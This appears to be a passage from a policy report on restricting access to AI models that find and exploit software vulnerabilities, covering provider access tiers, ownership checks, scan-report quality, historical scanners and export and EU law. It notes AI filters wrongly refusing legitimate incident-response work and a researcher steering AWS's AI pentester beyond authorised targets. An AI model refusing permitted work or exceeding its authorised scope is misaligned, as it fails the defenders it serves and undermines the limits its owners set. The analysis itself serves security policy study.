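These refusals were errors by Anthropic's own definitions. In its July list, Anthropic classifies log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign, and says that any blocks there are likely to be false positives. A log of a real attack contains the same commands as the attack, so a filter that looks for dangerous content can easily mistake the log for an attack.

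The incident soon led to a wider argument about safety rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the guardrails had impaired defence and there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones handled. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders need tools that will examine malicious code during an attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, points out that Delangue's business depends on open models. Hugging Face was more moderate in its disclosure. The company said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

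That advice is sound, but the case is weak evidence for removing filters. Nobody has reported how much time the team lost to the refusals, and the team found a substitute that worked. The attack also did not show that filters fail to stop attackers, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for its test. The case does show that a defender may need an answer within hours. Applying for looser filters during the attack would not have helped much if the review had taken seven business days, which is Anthropic's current target.

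### What can an owner prove?

A provider could ask for evidence of ownership that is harder to fake than a written claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000 requests for exploits, 990 from owners and ten from attackers, all worded alike. A filter that reads only the text and blocks 90% of requests would stop about nine attackers but also about 891 owners. An ownership check that 95% of owners and 20% of attackers can pass would stop eight attackers and only about 50 owners. Such a check can separate owners from attackers far better than the text alone, though the two attackers who pass may still do serious damage.

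Ownership checks suit live websites best. AWS's *Enable penetration test* explains that Amazon's security agent will attack a website only after the user verifies ownership by changing a record that the owner controls. The check covers the same site that the agent will attack, so an intruder cannot easily prove ownership of one site and then attack another.

The check can fail. *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, describes how Richard Fan got the agent to test websites that Fan did not control. Providers can fix a specific weakness like this, but text alone gives a filter no reliable sign of ownership. IANS recommends enforcing the limits on such agents outside the model, which agrees with Abbas and Xu.

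Source code is harder to tie to an owner. One version of OpenAI's Codex Security scans the GitHub repositories a user connects to it. It comes with special access to OpenAI's security models, which works only inside the product. This limits what the user can do with the models, but connecting a repository proves only that the user has access to that copy of the code. Anyone can copy a public project into a new repository that they fully control. The flaws in the copy are also in the original, so the results would be just as useful for attacking the project's users.

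Control of a private repository is better evidence of ownership, because few outsiders have the code. Requiring it would not stop a group like Midnight Blizzard, which has stolen source code before. Most companies' repositories contain open-source libraries, so a company that scans everything it controls will learn about flaws in other people's software.

It is also hard to verify who owns a smart contract. An owner gains most from scanning the code before release, when there is no public contract yet to prove control of. A thief could copy the code of a live contract and submit it as an unfinished draft.

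For open-source software, a provider could ask for proof that the user can publish official releases. An attacker would then have to steal a maintainer's account, which is much harder than copying the code. But this check would also turn away outsiders who find real flaws. For example, Calif and Wiz both found the PHP2Shell flaw, and neither could have released a new version of PHP.

A provider can avoid part of the problem by checking who receives the result instead of who asks for the scan. If proofs go only to a project's official security contact, an attacker gains little by requesting one. Anthropic's OSS Scanner already sends its findings to maintainers. Researchers who want a flaw repaired can work with this arrangement, but they could not use the proof to check their own work. The reports would still add to the maintainers' backlog.

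## Who gets access to the strongest tools, and how is entitlement checked?

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their strongest security models for organisations and professionals they have vetted. The vetting gives good evidence of who the users are but little that they own the code they search. Anthropic picked about 50 organisations in April 2026, added about 150 in June, and in October opened three access tiers that anyone working in security can apply for. Anthropic's OSS Scanner comes closer to checking ownership, because the company runs the model itself and reports only to a project's maintainers. Early access helped companies with paid engineers fix flaws before rival models caught up, but open-source projects had fixed only a few hundred flaws by then.

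Providers have tried three designs:

| Design | What the provider checks | What the user receives | How the provider limits misuse | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected organisations (Project Glasswing) | How many people depend on the organisation's software | The model | Few members, with strict security requirements | Everyone the provider did not pick |
| Tiers for verified professionals (Cyber Verification Program, Trusted Access for Cyber) | Identity, type of work and account security | The model with looser filters | Monitoring, and limits on each tier | People who cannot prove their identity or experience |
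| Reports only (OSS Scanner) | Whether the applicant maintains an important project | Reports on that project | Users never operate the model | New projects, most forks and outside researchers |

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the owners of the most widely used software to fix their code first.

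Partners ran the model themselves and could use it on open-source software as well as their own products. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The launch announcement does not explain how Anthropic would notice a partner searching someone else's product for a way to attack it.

Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings confidential. Critics objected that this could leave smaller organisations exposed to attacks, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public if they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026).

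The June expansion brought the number of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos model to about 200. The new members came from 15 countries and industries such as power, healthcare and communications, but Anthropic did not name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). By then, organisations had been lobbying for access for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would next prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

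### The three tiers

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the original Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the filters on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic merged the two on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company keeps a separate programme because the filters on its generally available models deliberately block most security work.

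The table shows Anthropic's terms at the start of December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and confirmation of flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on live systems, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
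| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most dangerous techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model that Anthropic kept from the public in April. A volunteer maintainer with an ordinary paid subscription can now apply to use it, but filters still block attack work.

An individual applicant must provide a government-issued photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. This evidence of identity deters criminals who don't want Anthropic to know their names, but a criminal with a clean record and a plausible job could pass.

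The Red Team tier requires much more. A company's own attack team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also give evidence of its skill, such as professional qualifications or conference talks, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Testing firms can qualify through an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw.

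None of these documents links an applicant to a particular piece of code. The terms restrict members to their own organisation's code, products and systems, with an exception for people who independently look for flaws and report them to the owner. A member who broke this rule on a public project would be running the same kind of search as an honest researcher, so the two could be told apart only by what they did with the result.

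Anthropic looks for misuse by members in the data it retains about their work. Organisations that already had an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models can use the programme without data retention, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data in storage they control.

The boundary between the Defense and Red Team tiers is also hard to enforce. Defense members may confirm that a flaw is real but may not develop exploits. For some flaws, though, a minimal proof of concept is practically an exploit, so Anthropic's filters must either block permitted work or let prohibited work through. The company warns members to expect some permitted work to be blocked.

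### Who do the tiers leave out?

The rules on exploit development exclude many legitimate owners. Individuals can get only Defense Access, so a lone maintainer who needs a full exploit to show that a flaw is urgent cannot build one through the programme. Small companies can apply for the Red Team tier, but many have no security certificate, dedicated testers or paid bug bounty. Even curl could not use its bug bounty as evidence, because it closed it in February.

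Limits on access matter less to software owners than it might seem, because owners rarely need more than a proof of concept and companies without an attack team can hire a testing firm. The firm needs separate approval from Anthropic to use the model for clients, who receive only finished reports or repaired code.

Some organisations may be refused access for reasons they can't change. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every new application for the Specialized tier with the US government. A power company outside the US might be refused because of where it operates, even if it has no security failings.

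Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without having to reapply for the current models. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids or flight software, and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team access. A software company that Anthropic picked in April may therefore have access that a similar company cannot now get. The system would be fairer if Anthropic held existing members to the same test after a transition period.

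The Defense tier is now a more realistic way to get help in an emergency, because its target has dropped from seven business days to two days. Owners should still apply before an attack, since two days is about half the length of the Hugging Face break-in.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has used tiered access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added levels for users who gave more proof that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme sets the access rules for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity initiative.

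OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access from when GPT-5.5 was the company's main model. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard filters. Approved defenders got the same model with more precise filters for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised attacks and for testing whether a flaw is exploitable. A large contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI restricts the newer GPT-6 Cyber in the same way.

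OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities and plans, and considers how much they could strengthen security for others. This favours large software companies and established researchers over an owner who only wants to protect a small product. These criteria are a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but a much less reasonable test of whether someone is entitled to search their own code for vulnerabilities.

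The terms allow work only on systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A strict reading would stop an outsider from searching an open-source project for vulnerabilities without its maintainers' permission, although anyone may read the code. Anthropic's terms are clearer on this point because they expressly allow independent research that ends in a private report to the owner.

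OpenAI admits in its application form for companies that the checks will not prevent all misuse. It argues that the checks, together with its other safeguards, reduce the risk enough to offer stronger capabilities to more defenders.

### What if someone steals an approved account?

Someone who takes over a verified account gets past every identity check, so both companies also check how well members protect their accounts. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the login to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply return to the standard level of access.

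Anthropic requires organisations in its Defense tier to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and to replace API keys every seven days. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use the model, so anyone who copies the key can use the model too. From 15 December, Defense members must use logins that resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

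A rough calculation with an invented theft rate shows why these measures matter. If each of about 200 Glasswing members filled 25 seats in the Specialized tier, 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, five would be stolen a year on average, and the chance of at least one theft would be over 99%. Better login security that cut the theft rate to 0.01% would lower that chance to about 39%.

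Even strong logins don't stop an approved user from sharing results or selling help to a criminal. Limiting the number of seats means fewer people could do this, and investigators can examine retained data afterwards. But an attacker may need only one working exploit, so a provider that discovers the misuse a week later may be too late to prevent an attack.

### Giving users a report instead of the model

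A provider can avoid much of this risk by running the model on its customers' behalf. In August, Anthropic argued that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic therefore let companies run Mythos 5 through its scanning tool, Claude Security, and began working with security firms to build the model into their products.

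Claude Security requires an Enterprise plan, and the customer chooses which code repository to scan. Anthropic intends the tool for code the customer owns. According to Anthropic's help page, each finding includes a suggested fix and an explanation of how an attack would work, what it would require and what damage it could do.

A criminal who scanned a copy of a public project could pass that explanation to an open-weight model, which might be able to build the exploit. An Enterprise contract makes this less likely because it identifies the customer. Still, restricting the output doesn't remove the need to check who owns the code.

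OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October 2026, checks entitlement more directly. A project's core maintainers apply through GitHub, so Anthropic can compare the applicant's account with the project's public record of who makes changes. Accepted projects get an initial scan and then periodic ones, all free. The maintainers can explain which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, but they never operate the model.

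According to its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic chooses projects by criteria similar to those of Google's OSS-Fuzz. The company looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure and user security, and considers how many people use a project and whether attackers can reach it over a network. Brand-new projects usually don't qualify, and neither do most forks, which are separate versions made from an existing project's code.

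New projects could gain the most from an audit. But if Anthropic accepted them freely, an attacker could copy an existing program, submit it as new and learn its flaws. Excluding new projects therefore protects the users of existing software, but it denies audits to honest developers who are just starting out. Scanning new projects but withholding any flaw also found in an older public project would reduce this trade-off, although an attacker could disguise the copy.

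According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, maintainers receive the scan reports by email. The reports explain how to reproduce each suspected flaw, so someone who broke into a maintainer's mailbox could get unrepaired flaws and instructions for triggering them. Attackers already have reason to target maintainers, who can change the official program, and these reports give them another reason.

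OpenAI's Patch the Planet also sends results to project owners, but through outside specialists such as Calif, the firm that audited PHP. Projects get experienced help as well as a scan, but an expert team can examine far fewer of them than an automatic service can.

### How good are OSS Scanner's reports?

Anthropic's reviewers cannot keep up with the vulnerabilities its models find, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026). Open-source projects can therefore opt in to its OSS Scanner service to receive reports without human review, rather than wait for a reviewer.

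Penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, examined 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. The findings came from 48 projects. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was invalid.

An invalid rate of one in 97 is very low for an automatic scanner. The sample is small, so the true rate for such findings could plausibly be as high as 5 or 6%, which an owner could still tolerate. Twelve of the 97 reports (12%) would have given the maintainers no new flaw to fix, although a duplicate usually takes less time to dismiss than a mistaken report.

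The test covered only the findings that the scanner rated most serious. The low-rated findings that curl received in November were mostly ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. A project can therefore expect the reports rated serious to be much more useful than the rest, and an overworked maintainer would benefit from reading them first.

Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software secures much of the internet, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued reports with a working exploit, which an engineer can check immediately. But OpenSSL has experienced security staff, and a volunteer with two free hours a week might see the same report differently.

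KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, argues that the service solves a problem for Anthropic but solves one for maintainers only if they have time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes a similar complaint. Anthropic partly agrees. It recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports, and lets them pause or leave at any time. Unreviewed findings have no fixed publication deadline, so a project that falls behind does not automatically expose its users, but a deadline may apply if Anthropic later confirms a finding.

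These rules make OSS Scanner useful mainly to well-run projects. Neglected projects, which may have more flaws, need someone to write and release fixes before more scans will help them.

### Did the head start lead to earlier fixes?

Some large software owners have fixed flaws found in their code. By May, Mozilla had fixed those that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150. Before Glasswing's launch, the owners of OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg had each fixed a flaw reported by Anthropic. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old. The FFmpeg flaw was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

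How long the head start lasted depends on the test. In May, Mythos Preview was somewhat ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym and far ahead on the stricter ExploitBench. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed Mythos Preview's scores on both in September, five months after Glasswing began. Attackers may have had to wait longer for comparable tools, since OpenAI also limits what unvetted users can do with its models.

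Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed when a comparable model from another company appeared.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026). Anthropic's open-source scans added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had been rated high or critical. Anthropic believes the true figure is at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey.

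These figures count flaws found, and the report gives no number for how many the partners fixed, which would better measure a head start. The partners that answered may also have had the most to report, in which case extrapolating from their results to all partners would exaggerate the total. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without listing the fixes in Anthropic's records.

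The public records give such different counts of fixes that critics and supporters can each cite one that suits them. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a figure repeated by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's dashboard gave 629 for the same date. Anthropic had published ledger entries for less than a fifth of its findings, which may explain part of the difference.

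VulnCheck also found 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue that credited Anthropic, and knew of attacks using two of them. So few known attacks could mean that the head start worked and users installed the fixes before attackers were ready, or that attackers had little interest in most of these flaws. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the attack rate for these flaws with the rate for similar flaws that other people found at the same time.

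Early access to one company's best model also does not always protect software from what users of other models could find. The scan of PHP with Claude Mythos, for example, missed the PHP2Shell flaws.

### Is it fair to choose who goes first?

The best argument for choosing which organisations get access is that some repairs protect far more people than others. A fix in a browser or operating system reaches a huge number of users, including small businesses that have never heard of Glasswing. If only 50 organisations can safely have a new model, they should be the ones whose software has the most users.

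Excluded owners usually lose nothing when Apple repairs a flaw in its own products, but they can lose in other ways. Attackers may move on to weaker targets once the large ones become harder to break into. A published fix may reveal a flaw that also exists in a smaller company's product. Partners also could not freely warn others about shared problems while they had to keep findings confidential. Anthropic removed that last disadvantage within two months, but could have done so at the start.

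Selective access also raises a commercial objection, because security firms without it have a harder time competing with those that have it. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and Anthropic now plans to put Mythos into its partners' tools. Small companies could then benefit from Mythos by buying those tools. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Under the December terms, Anthropic still decides who gets access, with the US government involved at the top tier, and can narrow or withdraw that access at its sole discretion.

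Hand-picking members for a few months was defensible when the alternatives were to release the model to everyone or leave even the most important software unscanned. The case for it weakened once Anthropic could verify applicants in large numbers, and it would be much harder to defend permanently. The October tiers have removed most of the unfairness for software owners who only need to find and confirm flaws.

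Owners who depend on these programmes still risk losing access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations after export controls were lifted, so government rules had interrupted their access. An owner whose release process requires a scan by one model could be unable to check a release during that time. Keeping a second model available, along with ordinary fuzzers and tests, would make such an interruption much less serious.

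Large open-source foundations can also give their projects access through a shared audit service. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of projects, built an automated audit system for one of its own programs in early 2026 and then turned it into a service that any Apache project can use. The service uses models of different strengths, including a light one that filters large amounts of code. A foundation already knows who maintains each of its projects, so it can send reports to the right people without asking for identity documents. It still needs a supplier for the models, but it can change supplier without making every maintainer apply again.

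## What can access limits achieve when similar tools are openly available?

Access limits can give owners time to fix flaws, but they stop working once attackers can get similar tools elsewhere. Tests from 2026 suggest that limits on closed models delay attackers hardly at all on easy flaws, by up to about seven months on reproducing known memory errors, and by an unknown but longer time on attacking a hardened browser. The delay helps companies with paid engineers much more than it helps volunteers, who fix flaws slowly. Export controls don't solve the problem because they exempt software that anyone can download. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead requires software companies to test and repair their products, which helps regardless of which tools attackers have.

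### SATAN

People argued about publishing dual-use security tools long before AI could write exploits. In December 1993, Dan Farmer of Sun Microsystems and Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology posted *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*. They argued that administrators often knew about only the most trivial attacks, so they could not judge how much protection they needed. They advised administrators to examine their own systems as an intruder would, but warned that testing other people's machines without permission could lead to legal action.

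The paper announced SATAN, a free program that checked computers over a network for well-known flaws and mistakes in their settings. Newspapers were alarmed. *Quotes about SATAN* includes comparisons to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses and to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Farmer's new employer, Silicon Graphics, let him choose between releasing SATAN only to its customers, turning it into a product or not releasing it. He refused all three and left, according to *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014).

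Farmer and Venema released SATAN to everyone in April 1995, but they took two precautions. They first gave early versions to testers, including emergency response teams and researchers at Bell Laboratories, according to the program's *Acknowledgements*. This let CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security problems, base its first advisory about SATAN on a test version. They also limited what the program could do. *What SATAN Is* (1995) explains that it reported problems without exploiting them and included a tutorial on fixing each one. Farmer and Venema had more intrusive tools but did not want to release them publicly.

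The main defence of SATAN was that intruders already knew about the flaws it checked for and had better tools. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, agreed that the flaws were all public, but pointed out that the information had been hard to find and collect. SATAN gave it to anyone who could run the program. A tool can therefore help attackers even if it contains nothing secret, because it saves them the work of gathering and applying what is known.

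The feared disaster did not happen, but many owners did not fix their systems. For *Shall We Dust Moscow?*, Farmer (1996) surveyed about 2,200 internet computers in late 1996 without breaking into any of them. *Conclusions and Recommendations* (Farmer, 1996) reports possible security problems on 65% of 1,734 prominent sites, including those of banks and newspapers, and on 33% of 469 randomly chosen computers. On 31% of the prominent sites, the problems looked serious enough to let an attacker in with almost no effort.

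These percentages are upper limits, and without a similar survey from before SATAN's release, nobody can say whether the tool had improved or worsened security. They show that a free scanner was not enough to make owners secure their machines. According to *Testing methodology*, only three owners contacted Farmer about the survey, although it could easily have looked like an attack in their records.

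### Metasploit

Unlike SATAN, which listed flaws, Metasploit supplied working attacks. H. D. Moore, who tested companies' defences for a living, released the first version in October 2003 with 11 exploits. By 2012 it had about 900, according to Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012). Moore told the publication that the main aim was to give defenders the same kind of tools that attackers already had.

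Moore (2010) recalls in *Metasploit and Money* that many people called Metasploit a terrible idea or a badly made one. Moore also admitted to Gasperson, in *Portrait*, that a large share of system administrators would consider him more useful to attackers than to defenders. According to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, critics worried that attackers could use a new exploit faster than organisations could patch thousands of machines.

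Moore replied in eWeek's *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits* that most of the exploits were based on code that was already public. In a handful of cases, Metasploit published the first public exploit for a flaw, and its developers later learned that criminal groups had already had one for some time. Moore also argued that owners can judge a defensive product only by attacking it.

Most of the code was already public, but Moore writes in his own history that typical public exploits were useless for professional work because they were poorly documented and hard to adapt. Metasploit's developers rewrote all 19 exploits in the second version from scratch and greatly improved most of them, which made them more useful to professional testers and presumably to criminals.

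Metasploit nonetheless became a standard tool for testers. The security company Rapid7 bought it in October 2009 and hired full-time staff to work on it, including an engineer to check its quality, according to Rapid7's *metasploit rising* (2009). The project stayed open source. Its success with professionals doesn't show that it prevented more attacks than it helped carry out.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* provides better evidence on publishing exploits, using data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also took about ten days longer to fix those flaws, which undermines the argument that early publication frightens them into acting faster.

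The comparison doesn't prove that publication caused the earlier attacks, since researchers and criminals may be drawn to the same flaws. But it doesn't support publishing an exploit before the patch, when owners have no official fix to install. It is much weaker evidence about publishing a tool for flaws that owners can already repair.

SATAN and Metasploit are imperfect precedents for AI because they mostly covered known flaws, so an owner who kept up with patches and settings faced little risk from them. An AI exploit generator can find flaws that nobody has patched. An openly available one is therefore more dangerous to careful owners, but also more useful to them, since it can show them flaws that older scanners would miss.

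### Why publish SCONE-bench but not A1?

Xiao and colleagues knew that SCONE-bench was dual use but published it anyway, mainly because attackers already had reason to build such tools. They released all the test cases first and promised that the rest of the software for running them would follow within weeks.

The argument that access limits achieve little is fairly strong for the test cases, which came from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of scripts that reproduce past thefts. It is weaker for the software that runs the agent, because a thief who wants such a tool may lack the skill or time to build it. Even an exploit for a contract that has already lost its money can be useful to thieves, because other contracts may contain the same mistake. In one test case, Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by looking for everything that shared the flaw, while GPT-5 took $1.12 million.

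Gervais and Zhou tested their exploit generator, A1, on real thefts. The January 2026 version of their paper does not announce a release of the code or give a reason for withholding it. It does include the addresses of the contracts they tested, the complete code of two attacks that A1 generated, and a sanitised description of the system meant to help others rebuild it.

Withholding A1's code probably delays a skilled attacker very little. A1 has no hand-written rules for finding flaws, so a competent programmer could build something similar from its description. Most of A1's ability comes from the language model, which is much harder to copy. Limiting access to strong models should therefore delay attackers more than keeping the surrounding software secret.

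### How much time does a restriction buy?

Restricting access to a closed model delays attackers until they can download an open-weight model that does the same task, and the length of the delay depends on the task.

Access limits do not delay many simpler attacks, because the attacker gains little from using a closed model instead of an open-weight one. In CyberDualEval, open-weight models already succeeded on about six in ten of the risky requests with checkable answers.

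Limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview kept a similar ability to reproduce known memory errors from the public for at most about seven months. By November, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview's April score on CyberGym, and any remaining gap would make little difference to an attacker.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up on full attacks against a hardened browser. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview completed 18 of the 41 attacks, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed none. These scores don't show how many months the gap will take to close. It could close suddenly, because a model that can do every step but the last still scores zero.

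How much seven months helps depends on how quickly owners repair their code. Each week, maintainers have been patching about 23 of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software. At that rate they would fix about 690 in seven months, or 15% of the 4,458 that were unpatched in early November, even if no new reports arrived. Companies using Claude Security patched about 700 flaws a week in its first three weeks, and at that rate they would fix about 21,000 in seven months. Adding maintainers could therefore help open-source users as much as extending the restriction.

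Restricting access to a model can give software owners a temporary advantage over attackers, and early access to the next model can renew it. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind closed ones, owners with early access can keep scanning their code with a better model than attackers can download. This works only for owners who get access and fix what they find, and attackers can narrow the gap by stealing an approved account or getting past a closed model's filters.

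### Can developers make open-weight models less dangerous?

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on filters or account checks, because users run the models on their own computers and can remove any filter. But they can leave some knowledge out of the model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and made available for download in November. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

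The new model gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so the safeguard cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. The effect was probably this small because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. A model that can follow a large program's logic and fix its own mistakes can work out many attacks without having read about them. Moonshot may also have missed some of the material, which would have made the removal less effective.

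Whether the 9.5-point drop would hinder an attacker depends on its cause. If the model fails at random, a second try makes up for the loss, because two independent attempts by the filtered model would succeed about 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single attempt by the unfiltered model. If the model now lacks particular techniques, repeating the attempt won't help, but the attacker could supply the missing information or train the model on it, since much of it is public.

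Removing data still has one advantage over a filter, because nobody can restore the missing knowledge by changing a setting. It can deter people who lack the skill to retrain a model. But it also affects software owners, who need some of the same knowledge to judge whether a flaw is dangerous. At 81%, the safeguard is better seen as a modest delay for unskilled attackers than as a reason to treat the model as safe.

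### Laws that restrict tools

Governments can restrict the tools or make software owners do more to protect their products. The table compares the main example of each.

| | Wassenaar controls | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Exporters of certain hacking tools | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| What they must do | Get a licence | Test, repair and report |
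| Free, publicly available software | Generally exempt | Exempt if non-commercial, with light duties for some supporting organisations |
| Effect once attackers have similar tools | Small | Still reduces the number of flaws |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among more than 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. It has no legal force of its own, so each member must write the controls into national law. In December 2013, the members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections in order to take data or run commands supplied from outside.

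The controls cover products specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. They were aimed largely at companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, but the wording also covered legitimate security work. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in May 2015, security companies objected that they might need a licence to send details of a flaw to a colleague or software maker abroad. The department dropped the proposal, and the US government sought changes to the agreement.

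In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from its export controls. Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers sharing the information needed to deal with a security incident. US rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022.

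These exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose, as OSS Scanner's reports do. A company can send a proof of concept to a maintainer in another country without first getting a licence. A court can also consider what someone did with the information, which an AI filter can't do while answering a request.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls cover software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software. A dedicated exploit generator seems to fit that description, but a general language model probably doesn't, even if it is better at building exploits, because it also writes letters and ordinary programs. The controls also generally exempt software that anyone may obtain and share without restriction, so they can apply to a tool sold privately to a few customers but not to a similar one that anyone can download. China, where the strongest open-weight models come from, is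 not a member of the arrangement.

Governments could remove the export-control exemption for published software, but that would make it harder for software owners and researchers to share defensive tools across borders, and it would not affect copies already in circulation. Export controls are more useful for stopping sales to particular buyers, such as a government known to spy on journalists, than for keeping a widely shared capability from criminals.

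### Laws that make owners test and repair

In 1996, Farmer suggested outside monitoring and a "stamp of approval" for secure sites, but thought the only real long-term solution was for software makers to sell more secure products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024, turns much of that solution into law. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, except products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules.

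The act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

From then on, manufacturers may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must test its security regularly, repair flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where suitable, these updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Automatic installation would shorten the patch gap. Manufacturers that break the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

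A ban on known flaws could tempt a manufacturer not to look for them. The requirement for regular testing reduces that temptation, though a manufacturer could still choose weak tests. Because the act does not name a tool or require AI, the standard can rise as tools improve, but regulators must decide when a manufacturer that skipped a cheap AI scan has tested too little.

Fines also give owners a reason to prevent damage to their users. The risk of a fine raises the owner's share of the loss without changing what attackers earn.

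Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose have no duties under the act. Organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, such as some foundations, count as "stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and meet some reporting duties, but regulators can't fine them.

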